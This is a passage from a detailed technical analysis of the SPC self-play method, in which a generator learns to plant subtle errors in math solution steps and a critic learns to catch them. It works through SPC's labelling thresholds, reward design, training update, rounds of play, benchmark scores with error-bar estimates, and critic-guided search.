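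Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the completion test and the judge placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. This suggests that a language model's judgments can improve completion labels even if they are too biased to use alone. SPC does not combine the two methods. Juneja and colleagues use a rule-based check instead.

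### What the strict thresholds buy

These measurements mostly concern the *Math-Shepherd* rule, which is looser than SPC's test. Chen and colleagues describe their test as strict and chose it to protect data quality. They can discard most rewrites because the generator can always produce more. A rewrite is also more likely to be wrong than an ordinary step, because the generator's task is to introduce an error.

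Other work supports both thresholds. Zhang and colleagues varied the success rate a step needed to count as correct, using eight completions per step and about 3 million training examples. Their PRMs got worse as they raised the cut-off, and the best rule was to call a step wrong only if every completion failed, as SPC does for its sneaky steps. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which deals with problems that include images, offers a theoretical argument for the original step's threshold. Among steps with at least one successful completion, those with the fewest successes are the most likely to be unreliable, and requiring a 75% success rate removes them.

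SPC accepts a rewritten step only if the success rate falls from at least 75% with the original step to zero with the rewritten one, with everything before the step held fixed. This large drop also makes it easier to attribute the failure to the rewritten step. Subhnil and colleagues found that when a solution became unrecoverable, the best success rate still available just before that step was usually already low, which makes it hard to blame a single step.

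SPC's sneaky steps therefore probably have much less label noise than the roughly 40% that Xie and colleagues measured. The critic also improved on tests labelled by people, which would be unlikely if its training labels were mostly wrong. But a strict test still gives the wrong result for a correct step that reliably derails the solver, or for a flawed step from which the solver reliably recovers. More continuations would not fix these errors, because they would only measure the solver's success rates more precisely.

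Chen and colleagues report no human check of the steps that passed. They also don't compare different thresholds or values of N, or test whether a sneaky step that defeats one solver defeats the other two. They released the critic's training data, so a mathematician could check the labels directly by grading a few hundred of the steps labelled incorrect. The grading could start with the steps the critic accepted, since correct steps mislabelled as incorrect are most likely to be among them.

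## Rewards and the training update

After the completion test, a program can score both players automatically. Chen and colleagues use only two rewards, +1 and −1.

| What happens | Generator's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The rewritten step fails the completion test | −1 | None |
| The rewritten step is valid and the critic rejects it | −1 | +1 |
| The rewritten step is valid and the critic accepts it | +1 | −1 |
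| The critic accepts an untouched correct step | None | +1 |
| The critic rejects an untouched correct step | None | −1 |

SPC's game is zero-sum (one player's gain equals the other's loss) only when the critic judges a valid sneaky step. If a rewrite fails the completion test, the generator loses a point and the critic gains nothing. On an untouched correct step, only the critic can gain or lose.

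Adversarial Taboo, one of the games that inspired SPC, is simpler. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays both sides. The attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it by accident, while the defender tries to guess it. A program can determine the result by searching the conversation for the word, and the two players' rewards always add up to zero. In SPC, the critic's verdict alone can't determine the result, because a rewritten step that the critic accepts may contain no error. The generator therefore has to pass the completion test as well as fool the critic.

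Of the starting generator's rewrites, 21.5% passed as valid sneaky steps, and the starting critic accepted 20.6% of those. About 4 rewrites in 100 therefore won by both passing and fooling the critic, which gives the generator an average reward of about −0.91.

### Why the critic also sees correct steps

If the critic were trained only on sneaky steps, it could get a reward of +1 every time by always answering "Incorrect". That would beat the starting critic, which averages about 0.59 on valid sneaky steps. On an equal mix of sneaky and correct steps, however, always answering "Incorrect" averages zero. The starting critic would average about 0.47 on that mix if it accepted correct steps as often as it did on PRM800K.

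*Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a model trained with reinforcement learning to judge whole solutions. When most of the training solutions were wrong, the model tended to call every solution false. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to solve problems and to check solutions, and also uses equal numbers of checks that should end in "Correct" and "Incorrect".

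Chen and colleagues instead balance the verdicts, training the critic on equal numbers of right and wrong ones. This balance does not by itself prevent a lean towards rejection. On a sneaky step, rewarding a right verdict and penalizing a wrong one both make "Incorrect" more likely, so every such sample pushes the critic towards rejecting. Samples with a correct step push it towards accepting for the same reason. The overall lean therefore depends mainly on the proportion of steps that are correct, which Chen and colleagues don't report.

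The rewards also penalize missed errors and false alarms equally. A critic therefore earns the most by accepting a step whenever the step is probably correct, given the mix of correct and incorrect steps it trains on. Most steps in ordinary solutions are correct, so a critic trained on an even mix may be too quick to reject them.

### Learning from finished games

Chen and colleagues first let two frozen models play thousands of games, then train on the stored results. This is called offline reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues did the same because generating fresh games for every update would be too slow. In SPC, the completion test adds to the time. At a win rate of 4 in 100, collecting 2,000 wins would take about 45,000 rewrites if the critic judged each valid one once.

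For the first round, Chen and colleagues collected 6,400 samples for the critic and 6,000 for the generator. The generator's data contain 2,000 rewrites that failed the completion test, 2,000 that passed but did not fool the critic, and 2,000 that passed and fooled it.

Each sample consists of an input x, an output y and a reward. The output is everything the player writes, so y includes the critic's analysis as well as its verdict, or the generator's plan as well as the rewritten step. Training changes the model's parameters, θ, in the direction given by the average of this expression over the samples:

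[π_θ(y | x) / π_old(y | x)] × A(x, y) × ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x)

The last factor is the direction in which a small parameter change raises the log-probability of y fastest. Supervised fine-tuning follows this direction for every example. Here the advantage A can be positive or negative, so training makes some outputs more likely and others less likely.

The update applies a single advantage to the whole output. If a critique's analysis is mostly sound but its verdict is wrong, the update makes the whole critique less likely. The generator's plan also becomes more or less likely together with the step it led to.

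### Correcting for old data

The stored outputs come from π_old, the frozen model that played the games. As training changes the model, these outputs become less typical of what it would write now. The first factor in the formula, the importance ratio, corrects for this change. If the current model is twice as likely as the old one to write a critique, that critique gets twice the weight, because it would appear twice as often in fresh data. A critique that the model has almost stopped writing gets almost no weight, which keeps the update from pushing down ever harder on outputs that have already become rare.

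The ratio for a whole output is the product of the ratios for its tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time. Small changes therefore compound, and a few outputs can dominate the update. A 200-token critique counts 7.3 times as much if every token becomes 1% more likely, and 0.13 times as much if every token becomes 1% less likely.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) point out in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that this correction is right on average but that its variance typically grows exponentially with output length. They consider it impractical for training language models. According to *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), practical implementations usually apply a separate ratio to each token instead. SPC's published formula uses the ratio for the whole output, with no cap. This is less risky because SPC's critiques are short,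 the critic's first-round data give only 100 updates per pass with batches of 64, and the learning rate is less than half that of the supervised stage.

The importance ratio corrects for changes in the model but not for how Chen and colleagues select the data. The starting generator's rewrites fail the completion test more than four times as often as they pass it and then get caught, but each of these outcomes makes up a third of the training data. Getting caught therefore influences the generator much more than it would if the data were a random sample of its games.

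### Working out the advantages

The advantage compares an output's reward with the average and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

A(x, y) = R(x, y) − b − β KL[π_θ ‖ π_ref]

R is the reward, either +1 or −1, and the baseline b is the average reward of all the samples. The last term is the penalty, explained below.

The generator's data contain one win for every two failures, so the baseline is b = (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3. Before the penalty, a win has an advantage of 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, and a failure of either kind has −1 + 1/3 = −2/3. Each win counts twice as much as each failure, which makes up for failures being twice as common. In the critic's data, half the verdicts are right and half are wrong, so its baseline is zero and its advantages are +1 and −1.

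Some evidence supports setting this balance by choosing the samples. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) compares choosing different samples with shifting the baseline as ways to change the effective share of positive examples. Choosing the samples gave slightly but consistently better results.

SPC's baseline is cruder than the one in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method that Chen and colleagues cite as an inspiration. As *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) explains, GRPO samples several outputs for the same input, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the spread of the rewards. If a critic catches an obvious error in all eight of its critiques, GRPO gives each critique an advantage of zero, because all eight earned the same reward. With SPC's single average, each would have an advantage of +1, even though the critic has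 nothing left to learn about that step.

### Staying close to the starting model

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the current model with π_ref, the model before reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues set β, the weight of the penalty, to 0.1.

A common way to estimate the divergence from a single output is log[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. Suppose a critique with an advantage of +1 becomes ten times as likely as it was at the start. The penalty is then 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.23, which reduces the advantage to 0.77. The advantage reaches zero once the critique is about 22,000 times as likely, which in a 200-token critique takes an average rise of only about 5% in each token's probability. The estimate is negative for outputs that have become less likely, so the penalty also limits how far training can suppress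 a losing critique.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* tested a plain policy-gradient method on written-out reasoning, without such a penalty or careful treatment of the importance ratio. Performance improved at first, then collapsed as the model moved away from the one that had produced the data.

Chen and colleagues also add the supervised fine-tuning loss, with a weight of 0.15, to keep training stable. They do not specify which examples it uses. If it uses the original fine-tuning examples, PRM800K's human labels continue to influence both players during self-play. If it uses the game samples, the effect is closer to lowering the baseline. Cao and colleagues show that the two are equivalent when the supervised loss uses the same data as the update and the update has no importance ratio. Early in training, when the ratio is close to 1, a weight of 0.15 on all the critic's samples would change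 its advantages from +1 and −1 to about +1.15 and −0.85.

Cheng and colleagues use a very similar update for Adversarial Taboo, with a supervised loss on general instructions to preserve the model's other language abilities. But they found that negative advantages could make training unstable and damage those abilities, so they trained each side only on the games it won. Chen and colleagues train on lost games too. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* supports this choice, since negative examples improved its results, but Chen and colleagues did not test a version of SPC that trains only on wins.

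### Two critiques of the same step

For each valid sneaky step, the critic writes four critiques. When the verdicts differ, Chen and colleagues pair a critique that reaches the right verdict with one that reaches the wrong verdict. The two have the same input and advantages of +1 and −1. Leaving aside the importance ratio and the penalty, together they move the model in this direction:

∇_θ log π_θ(right critique | x) − ∇_θ log π_θ(wrong critique | x)

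Features shared by the paired critiques, such as their format, largely cancel out in the update, leaving the difference between an analysis that leads to the right verdict and one that does not. The average reward within each pair is zero, the same as the baseline for the whole dataset. Pairing therefore gives SPC much of the benefit of GRPO's separate baseline for each input. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that GRPO itself works by contrasting the right and wrong outputs for the same input when outputs are graded only as right or wrong.

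Without pairs, the right verdicts would come mostly from easy steps and the wrong ones mostly from hard steps. The model would often learn that a critique of a hard step was bad without getting an example of a better one.

Pairs are scarcest for the errors that the critic most needs to learn about. If it catches an error with probability q, its four critiques include both verdicts with probability

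1 − q⁴ − (1 − q)⁴

The chance that an error produces a pair is 88% when the critic catches it half the time, 59% when it catches it one time in five, and 19% at one time in twenty. An error that the critic never catches can't produce a pair.

Pairing had a modest effect. After the first round, the critic averaged 76.8% on ProcessBench with paired samples and 75.0% without them, up from 70.8% before self-play, so most of the improvement did not depend on pairing. The test has 3,400 steps, so each score has a sampling error of roughly three quarters of a point, and Chen and colleagues report no repeated training runs. A poor choice of opponent made the critic worse in a second round, where pairing made a difference of only 0.4 points (72.0% and 71.6%).

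### A generator that answers only to the critic

Chen and colleagues also tested removing the generator's penalty for failing the completion test. They trained a version only on valid sneaky steps, with those the critic accepted as positive samples and those it rejected as negative ones. The table compares this version with the starting generator and the normal one after a single round. The last column is the product of the other two, which gives the share of all rewrites that both pass the test and fool the starting critic.

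| Generator | Passes the completion test | Win rate against the starting critic | Wins per 100 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 21.5% | 20.6% | 4.4 |
| After round 1 | 25.4% | 32.5% | 8.3 |
| After round 1, trained without failed rewrites | 12.1% | 19.6% | 2.4 |

Without the penalty, training made the generator worse than it was at the start, probably because the easiest way to make a step look correct is to introduce no error. The critic's verdict rewards small, plausible changes, and nothing in this training data discourages changes too small to make the step wrong. In the normal data, half of the negative samples, which training makes less likely, are rewrites that failed the completion test.

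The win rate also failed to improve, which is harder to explain because it counts only valid sneaky steps. As the changes became milder, the solver may have recovered from most of the remaining errors. The few rewrites that still made every continuation fail would then tend to contain blatant errors, which the critic catches easily. Leaving out the failed rewrites may also have left the generator with less training data, since Chen and colleagues do not mention replacing them.

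A weak generator is also a problem for the critic, because it supplies fewer of the errors that the critic misses. At the rates in the table, the generator trained without failed rewrites would need about three and a half times as many attempts as the normal one for the same number of wins.

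## Rounds of play and detection accuracy

SPC's players went through two rounds of self-play. Chen and colleagues number the models by round, so Sneaky-0 and Critic-0 are the generator and critic from supervised fine-tuning. These two played the first round, and training on the results produced Sneaky-1 and Critic-1. For the second round, Chen and colleagues had Sneaky-1 play Critic-0, because they got a worse critic when Sneaky-1 played Critic-1.

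| Round | Players | New critic samples | New generator samples | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sneaky-0 and Critic-0 | 6,400 | 6,000 | Turns Sneaky-0 and Critic-0 into Sneaky-1 and Critic-1 |
| 2 | Sneaky-1 and Critic-0 | 6,800 | 6,000 | Starts again from Sneaky-0 and Critic-0, uses both rounds' data, and produces Sneaky-2 and Critic-2 |

Critic-1 and Critic-2 are both trained directly from Critic-0, although the paper's term "self-evolution" suggests that each critic builds on the last. Critic-2 differs from Critic-1 in having trained on more games, about half of them against a better generator. Starting again each round has an advantage, as it did for the verifier in the Kirchner game, because the critic keeps practising on older kinds of error while it learns new ones.

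### An opponent that rarely wins

Critic-0 missed 32.5% of Sneaky-1's valid sneaky steps, but Critic-1 missed only 13.2%. When Chen and colleagues mixed games between Sneaky-1 and Critic-1 with the first round's data, the resulting critic scored 72.0% on ProcessBench, compared with 76.8% for Critic-1 and 70.8% for Critic-0. Replacing Critic-1 with Critic-0 in the second round's games raised the score to 77.7%.

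They compare this to chess, where people improve most against opponents of similar strength. If the critic wins nearly every game, it has little to learn from them, and pairs of right and wrong critiques become scarcer. If a critic were equally likely to catch every sneaky step, its four critiques would include both verdicts for 78% of Sneaky-1's steps with Critic-0 and 43% with Critic-1. The real shares must be lower, since some errors are easier to catch than others.

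A shortage of useful training examples would explain why a critic stops improving, but not why it loses almost five points it had gained from the first round's data alone. Chen and colleagues suggest overfitting, and training could have gone wrong in at least two ways that have little to do with the balance between generator and critic.

One difference between the two versions is who wrote the critiques. In the version that worked, Critic-0 wrote all of them in both rounds, and training started from Critic-0, so every importance ratio was exactly 1 at the start. In the version that failed, Critic-0 wrote the first round's critiques and Critic-1 wrote the second's. No matter which model training started from, a large part of the data came from a different one, and the ratios for whole critiques can then be far from 1.

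The other possible cause of the failure is the model that training started from. Chen and colleagues say they trained Critic-2 from Critic-0, but not which model they started from in the failed version. If it was Critic-1, it was trained on the first round's data twice, which would fit their guess about overfitting.

The successful second round has its own confound, because Critic-2 had both a better opponent for part of its training and about twice as much data as Critic-1. Critic-2 trained on 13,200 samples (the total given in Chen and colleagues' conference slides), and Critic-1 trained on 6,400. A third critic, trained on 13,200 samples from Sneaky-0 alone, would have separated the two effects, but Chen and colleagues report no such run.

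### What the generators learned

The NeurIPS version gives figures for all three generators. Chen and colleagues ran the completion test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the solver, then showed the valid sneaky steps to Critic-0 and Critic-1. The last two columns show the pass rate multiplied by each win rate.

| Generator | Passes the completion test | Win rate against Critic-0 | Win rate against Critic-1 | Passes and fools Critic-0 | Passes and fools Critic-1 |
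|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaky-0 | 21.5% | 20.6% | 12.1% | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| Sneaky-1 | 25.4% | 32.5% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 3.4% |
| Sneaky-2 | 33.6% | 30.3% | 14.8% | 10.2% | 5.0% |

The generator's overall success against Critic-0 more than doubled. The first round mostly made its errors harder to spot, and the second mostly raised the share of rewrites that passed the completion test. The win rate against Critic-0 fell from 32.5% to 30.3% in the second round, but this may be noise. Chen and colleagues don't report how many steps they used, but with 1,000 valid steps from each generator, the difference would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

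Sneaky-1's win rate was 11.9 points higher than Sneaky-0's against Critic-0, but only 1.1 points higher against Critic-1. This makes sense because Sneaky-1 and Critic-1 learned from the same round of play, so the critic was learning to reject the same tricks that the generator was learning to repeat after they had fooled Critic-0.

Critic-1 was also more likely than Critic-0 to reject a step, whether the step was right or wrong. On PRM800K's test steps, it rejected 86.1% of the wrong ones, up from 74.2% for Critic-0, but accepted only 59.4% of the correct ones, down from 67.8%. A critic that rejected everything would hold any generator's win rate to zero. Some of the imbalance that spoiled the second round therefore came from Critic-1's greater tendency to answer "Incorrect" rather than from skill at finding errors.

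Nobody has published a win rate against Critic-2, the critic the procedure is meant to produce, so it is unknown whether it resists Sneaky-2 any better than Critic-1 does. All the evidence for Critic-2 comes from steps that people labelled.

### Three tests of single steps

Chen and colleagues built their tests from three existing collections, and half of the steps in each test are wrong.

The ProcessBench test has 3,400 steps. It includes the first wrong step from each flawed solution, with everything after that step discarded, and one randomly chosen correct step from each correct solution. The PRM800K test has 1,341 pairs of steps, and both steps in each pair continue the same partial solution. The DeltaBench test has 1,542 steps, all from solutions to math problems.

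This task is easier than the one ProcessBench was designed for. Zheng and colleagues ask a model to read a whole solution and either find the first error or declare the solution correct. Suppose a critic accepts 90% of correct steps and rejects 80% of wrong ones, and its mistakes are independent. It scores 85 on an even mix of single steps. To find an error in the fifth step of a solution, it has to accept four correct steps and then reject the fifth, which happens 52% of the time. It accepts every step of a correct seven-step solution 48% of the time. The original ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of these two success rates, so this critic would score about 50.

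Scores on the two versions therefore can't be compared. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 32.6 on the original task and 62.8 on the single steps, while the PRM trained on PRM800K scores 56.5 and 69.7. Chen and colleagues have a good reason for the change, because a critic that guides a solver judges each step as it arrives, and the solver should fix a mistake before continuing.

It is less clear how Chen and colleagues found 1,700 correct steps in ProcessBench. Its labellers judged only 1,179 of the 3,400 solutions to be free of errors, but 1,700 have the right final answer. This suggests that Chen and colleagues counted those 1,700 as the correct solutions, although 521 of them contain a wrong step. The labels are still right if they drew only steps that come before the error. If they drew from anywhere in the solution, some of the "correct" steps are wrong, and a critic loses points for correctly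 flagging them. The test files are public, so this would be easy to check.

Some labels are uncertain regardless of how the sampling worked. Zheng and colleagues report that the first three labellers agreed on 66.7% of flawed solutions to grade-school problems, but only 47.8% of flawed solutions to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets. They warn that inaccurate labels may remain, particularly on Olympiad-level problems, so even a perfect critic would probably not score 100 on those problems.

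The correct and incorrect steps in ProcessBench also come from different solutions, so they can differ in ways unrelated to correctness. Among the grade-school solutions, 37 of the 41 by Qwen2-1.5B, a very small model, contain an error, compared with 2 of the 23 by Qwen2.5-72B. A critic could therefore score slightly higher by learning to mark steps as incorrect when they are written in the style of a weak model. This isn't possible with PRM800K's pairs, because both steps in a pair follow the same partial solution and come from the same solver.

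DeltaBench differs most from what the critic was trained on. He, Li and colleagues (2025) built it in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* from long solutions by models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. GPT-4 grouped the paragraphs of each solution into sections, each covering one subtask, and people with master's degrees or doctorates marked every section that contained an error. Across all subjects, the average solution has 16 sections and about 4,400 tokens, while the limit for a whole training example in SPC's supervised stage was 4,096 tokens.

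The original task is to find all the wrong sections, so a wrong step in this test may not be the first error, and the partial solution before it may already contain mistakes. Those mistakes make the step harder to judge because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, a step that follows correctly from a wrong number isn't clearly right or wrong. This is why ProcessBench stops at the first error.

### Accuracy by round

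The table extends the earlier comparison to both rounds of play and to more baselines. Each figure is again the average percentage of steps the model judged correctly.

| Model | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM | 62.1 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, a PRM | 69.7 | 73.6 | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 63.4 | 54.6 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 69.3 | 59.0 | 44.7 |
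| GPT-4o | 70.1 | 68.5 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.2 | 71.4 | 50.9 |
| Critic-0 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 54.9 |
| Critic-1 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
| Critic-2 | 77.7 | 75.8 | 60.5 |

Critic-2 has the best average on all three tests. It beats GPT-4o, a far larger model, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the reasoning model that drafted its first training examples. Its lead over the distilled model is smallest on ProcessBench, at 2.5 points, and the distilled model leads 81.3 to 80.8 on the MATH part of that test. The comparison may be a little unfair to the distilled model, because Chen and colleagues don't explain how they scored its replies that lacked a clear verdict.

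Self-play used only MATH problems, but the critic also improved on other kinds of problems. From Critic-0 to Critic-2, its ProcessBench score rose by 6.7 points on MATH, 6.2 on grade-school problems, 8.7 on OlympiadBench and 6.0 on Omni-MATH.

Zheng and colleagues removed every problem that also appears in ProcessBench from PRM800K before training their PRM on it. Chen and colleagues took their problems from the same training set but mention no such filter, so their critic may have been trained on some of the MATH problems in its test, which would make those problems' steps easier to judge. But the critic improved about as much on the other three parts of ProcessBench, which contain no MATH problems, so this overlap probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

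SPC's games and ProcessBench also share solvers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote solutions for the games and 877 of the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, or about a quarter. The critic first encountered these newer solvers in round 1, which may be why its score rose by 6.0 points on ProcessBench but only 1.8 on PRM800K, where the steps come from the GPT-4 model it had already seen steps from. If so, the gain would be legitimate but would have little to do with sneakiness. Separate scores for each solver would help settle this, but Chen and colleagues don't report them.

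### Missed errors and false alarms

An average doesn't show which kind of mistake a critic makes. For PRM800K and DeltaBench, Chen and colleagues also report correct recall (the share of correct steps the critic accepts) and error recall (the share of wrong steps it rejects).

| Model | PRM800K, correct recall | PRM800K, error recall | DeltaBench, correct recall | DeltaBench, error recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
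| Critic-0 | 67.8 | 74.2 | 45.9 | 64.0 |
| Critic-1 | 59.4 | 86.1 | 68.4 | 49.3 |
| Critic-2 | 74.8 | 76.9 | 68.2 | 52.8 |

On DeltaBench, Critic-2's error recall is 11.2 points lower than Critic-0's. Its average is higher only because the share of correct steps it accepts is 22.3 points higher. It misses nearly half of the errors in long solutions.

The first round made the critic harsher on PRM800K and more lenient on DeltaBench. Chen and colleagues don't explain why, but one guess fits both shifts. Critic-0 may have been rejecting DeltaBench steps because they looked unfamiliar, since reasoning models write down doubts, false starts and unfinished thoughts. Training on solutions by three new solvers could have made the critic more tolerant of unfamiliar styles, while the sneaky steps could have made it stricter on MATH solutions in the familiar, tidy format.

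On PRM800K, Critic-2 is balanced again. From Critic-0 to Critic-2, correct recall rose by 7.0 points and error recall by 2.7, though the gain in error recall is small enough to be chance. So on the two tests with separate figures for correct and error recall, the game mostly reduced the critic's false alarms, although it was designed to teach the critic to catch subtle errors.

Critic-2's lower false-alarm rate is useful when most steps are correct. Suppose one step in ten is wrong and each critic performs as it does on PRM800K. Out of 1,000 steps, Critic-2 would reject 77 of the 100 wrong ones and 227 of the 900 correct ones, so about a quarter of its rejections would be right. Critic-1 would catch 86 errors but reject 365 correct steps, so fewer than a fifth of its rejections would be right. A test set with equal numbers of correct and wrong steps makes both critics look more useful than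 they would be on ordinary solutions, where errors are rarer.

A critic can also trade one kind of mistake for the other without getting any better at telling steps apart. Signal detection theory, a standard way to compare judges who lean differently, separates the two. It supposes that each step gives the judge some impression of wrongness, that these impressions follow one bell curve for correct steps and another of the same width for wrong steps, and that the judge rejects whatever falls above a cut-off. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, measures how well the judge tells the steps apart:

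d′ = z(correct recall) + z(error recall)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A judge who guesses has a d′ of zero, even when guessing one answer more often than the other.

By this measure, the critic improved in both rounds on both tests, with d′ rising from 1.11 to 1.32 to 1.40 on PRM800K and from 0.26 to 0.46 to 0.54 on DeltaBench. If Critic-2 rejected correct steps as often as Critic-0 did, the model predicts that it would catch about 83% of the errors on PRM800K instead of 74%, and about 74% on DeltaBench instead of 64%. Self-play made the critic better at recognizing errors, but the trained critic was biased toward accepting steps, so most of the improvement showed up as more correct steps accepted.

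Some DeltaBench results cast doubt on the test. Llama-3.1-70B accepts 22.5% of the wrong steps but only 11.7% of the correct ones, and Qwen2.5-32B shows the same pattern less strongly. Both models' averages are more than four standard errors below 50, the score expected from random guessing, which rules out bad luck. Something other than correctness must therefore distinguish the two groups of steps and mislead these models. For instance, correct steps might more often be tentative, and wrong ones more often confident conclusions. If so, part of the critic's gain on this test could come from no longer being misled by that cue.

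### Which gains exceed the noise

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urges researchers to quantify the precision of the results that they get from testing language models. Chen and colleagues give no error bars for their detection scores, but the numbers of steps allow an estimate. If a critic judges a share p of n steps correctly, its score has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 77% on 3,400 steps has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1 point if the two sets of mistakes are independent. A gain smaller than twice its standard error could easily be chance.

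| Test | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 | Total gain | Standard error of a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 6.0 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| PRM800K | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| DeltaBench | 3.9 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 1.7 |

The total gains are all at least three standard errors, so Critic-2 is more accurate than Critic-0 on these tests. The gains from individual rounds are less certain. The first round clearly helped on ProcessBench and probably on DeltaBench, and the second probably helped on PRM800K.

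The second round's 0.9-point gain on ProcessBench is not established, and its size depends on how Chen and colleagues average the scores. They weight the four parts of the test equally, although the grade-school part has 400 steps and the others have 1,000 each. If every step counts equally, Critic-1 scores 75.9 and Critic-2 scores 76.5, a difference of 0.6 points, or about 20 steps out of 3,400.

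Both critics judged the same steps, so they can be compared more precisely than in the table by looking only at the steps that one got right and the other got wrong. A net gain of 20 would be convincing if there were no more than about 100 such steps. There are very likely more, because the two critics trained on such different amounts of data and their recalls on PRM800K differ so much. Chen and colleagues have not released Critic-1's weights, so outsiders would have to retrain it to count these disagreements.

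The evidence for the second round is stronger when the three tests are combined, with an average gain of 1.9 points and a standard error of about 0.8. In the failed second round, the drop from 76.8% to 72.0% is more than four standard errors, which is too large for sampling error to explain.

None of these estimates accounts for random variation between training runs. Training the same critic twice on the same data, with the samples in a different order, would produce two somewhat different models. Without repeated runs, we don't know how much their scores would differ. If they differed by two or three points, that would be too little to explain the large gain in round 1, but it would make the comparison between the failed and successful second rounds much weaker.

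### Where a PRM draws the line

Critic-2 scores 8.0 points higher than the best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, on ProcessBench. On PRM800K and DeltaBench, its lead is about 2 points, which is less than two standard errors on either test. Even these small leads depend on a choice unrelated to how well the PRM scores steps.

A PRM's score counts as a rejection when it falls below a chosen cut-off, which Chen and colleagues don't state. On DeltaBench, *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM rejected 98.8% of the wrong steps but accepted only 7.7% of the correct ones, while the Qwen PRM rejected only 26.8% of the wrong steps but accepted 90.1% of the correct ones. Chen and colleagues take these lopsided results as evidence that PRMs trained on short solutions fail on long ones, but the results may only reflect a poorly chosen cut-off.

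He and colleagues anticipated this problem, arguing that cut-offs chosen on other collections of steps may be unreliable for DeltaBench because its long solutions are so different. They instead count a section as wrong if its score is more than one standard deviation below that PRM's average on the dataset. With this rule, a newer PRM from the Qwen team, which Chen and colleagues did not test, scored 29.6 on the mathematical solutions, slightly above GPT-4o's 28.6 and far above Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 11.6. These scores measure how well a model finds all the wrong sections of a solution, so they are low for every model.

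Since d′ doesn't depend on the cut-off, it gives a rough idea of how well a model could do with a better one. The Qwen PRM has a d′ of 0.67 on DeltaBench, against 0.54 for Critic-2, so with a well-placed cut-off it might match or beat the critic. The estimate is unreliable when a model favours one answer as strongly as the Qwen PRM does on DeltaBench. *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM, which did no better than guessing on PRM800K, would have a d′ of 0.83, which is hard to believe. On PRM800K, where the Qwen PRM is balanced, its d′ is 1.26 and Critic-2's is 1.40.

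Moving the cut-off doesn't always help much. Zheng and colleagues set the cut-off for two other PRMs to the value that worked best on grade-school problems, then tried the best value for each part of ProcessBench separately. For the larger PRM, using separate values raised the score only from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench and from 53.6 to 54.4 on MATH. However, ProcessBench's solutions are all fairly short, and their lengths differ much less from one another than from those of DeltaBench's solutions.

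A fairer test would drop the cut-off and measure how often a PRM gives the wrong step in a PRM800K pair the lower score. The critic could be tested in a similar way if it wrote several critiques of each step and used the share ending in "Incorrect" as an error score. Users could also set a threshold on that share to choose how readily the critic flags a step, instead of relying on the tendency it had at the end of training.

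Chen and colleagues' critic outperformed the other models they tested, but they call it state of the art "among all models" without having tested the strongest critics of the time. Zheng and colleagues had already measured scores of 61.9 for GPT-4o, 71.5 for the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini on the original ProcessBench task. Critic-2 beat GPT-4o by 7.6 points on the single-step version, but the only reasoning model it was compared with had 7 billion parameters.

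## Using the critic to guide search

A critic that judges single steps can intervene while a solver is still writing. In SPC's guided search, the solver writes one step, stopping at the blank line that ends it, and the critic judges it. If the verdict is "Correct", the step joins the partial solution and the solver goes on to the next one. If it is "Incorrect", the program discards the step and the solver writes another from the same point. After five attempts, the program lets the step through regardless, so repeated rejections can't stop the search.

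Chen and colleagues don't describe showing the critique to the solver. The solver just samples again, and any change in its output comes from the randomness of sampling. The search therefore uses only the critic's one-word verdict, and the critic's analysis matters only if it makes that verdict more accurate.

### Catching an error before it spreads

Programs usually apply PRMs after the solver has finished, using the combined step scores to pick one of several complete solutions or to weight a vote. Chen and colleagues object that everything a solver writes after its first error is wasted, and that a PRM's scores for those later steps are unreliable. Scoring finished solutions also can't help when none of them is correct.

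Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example of this in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*. A hexagon inside a circle of radius 5 has four sides of length 6 and two equal sides of unknown length. In one solution, the solver wrongly assumes that the four known sides take up exactly half the circle. A PRM scores this step only 0.179 out of 1, but by then the solution is complete, and all the other sampled solutions are wrong too. When the PRM helps check each step as it appears, the solver instead writes that the six central angles add up to 360° and reaches the right answer, 14/5.

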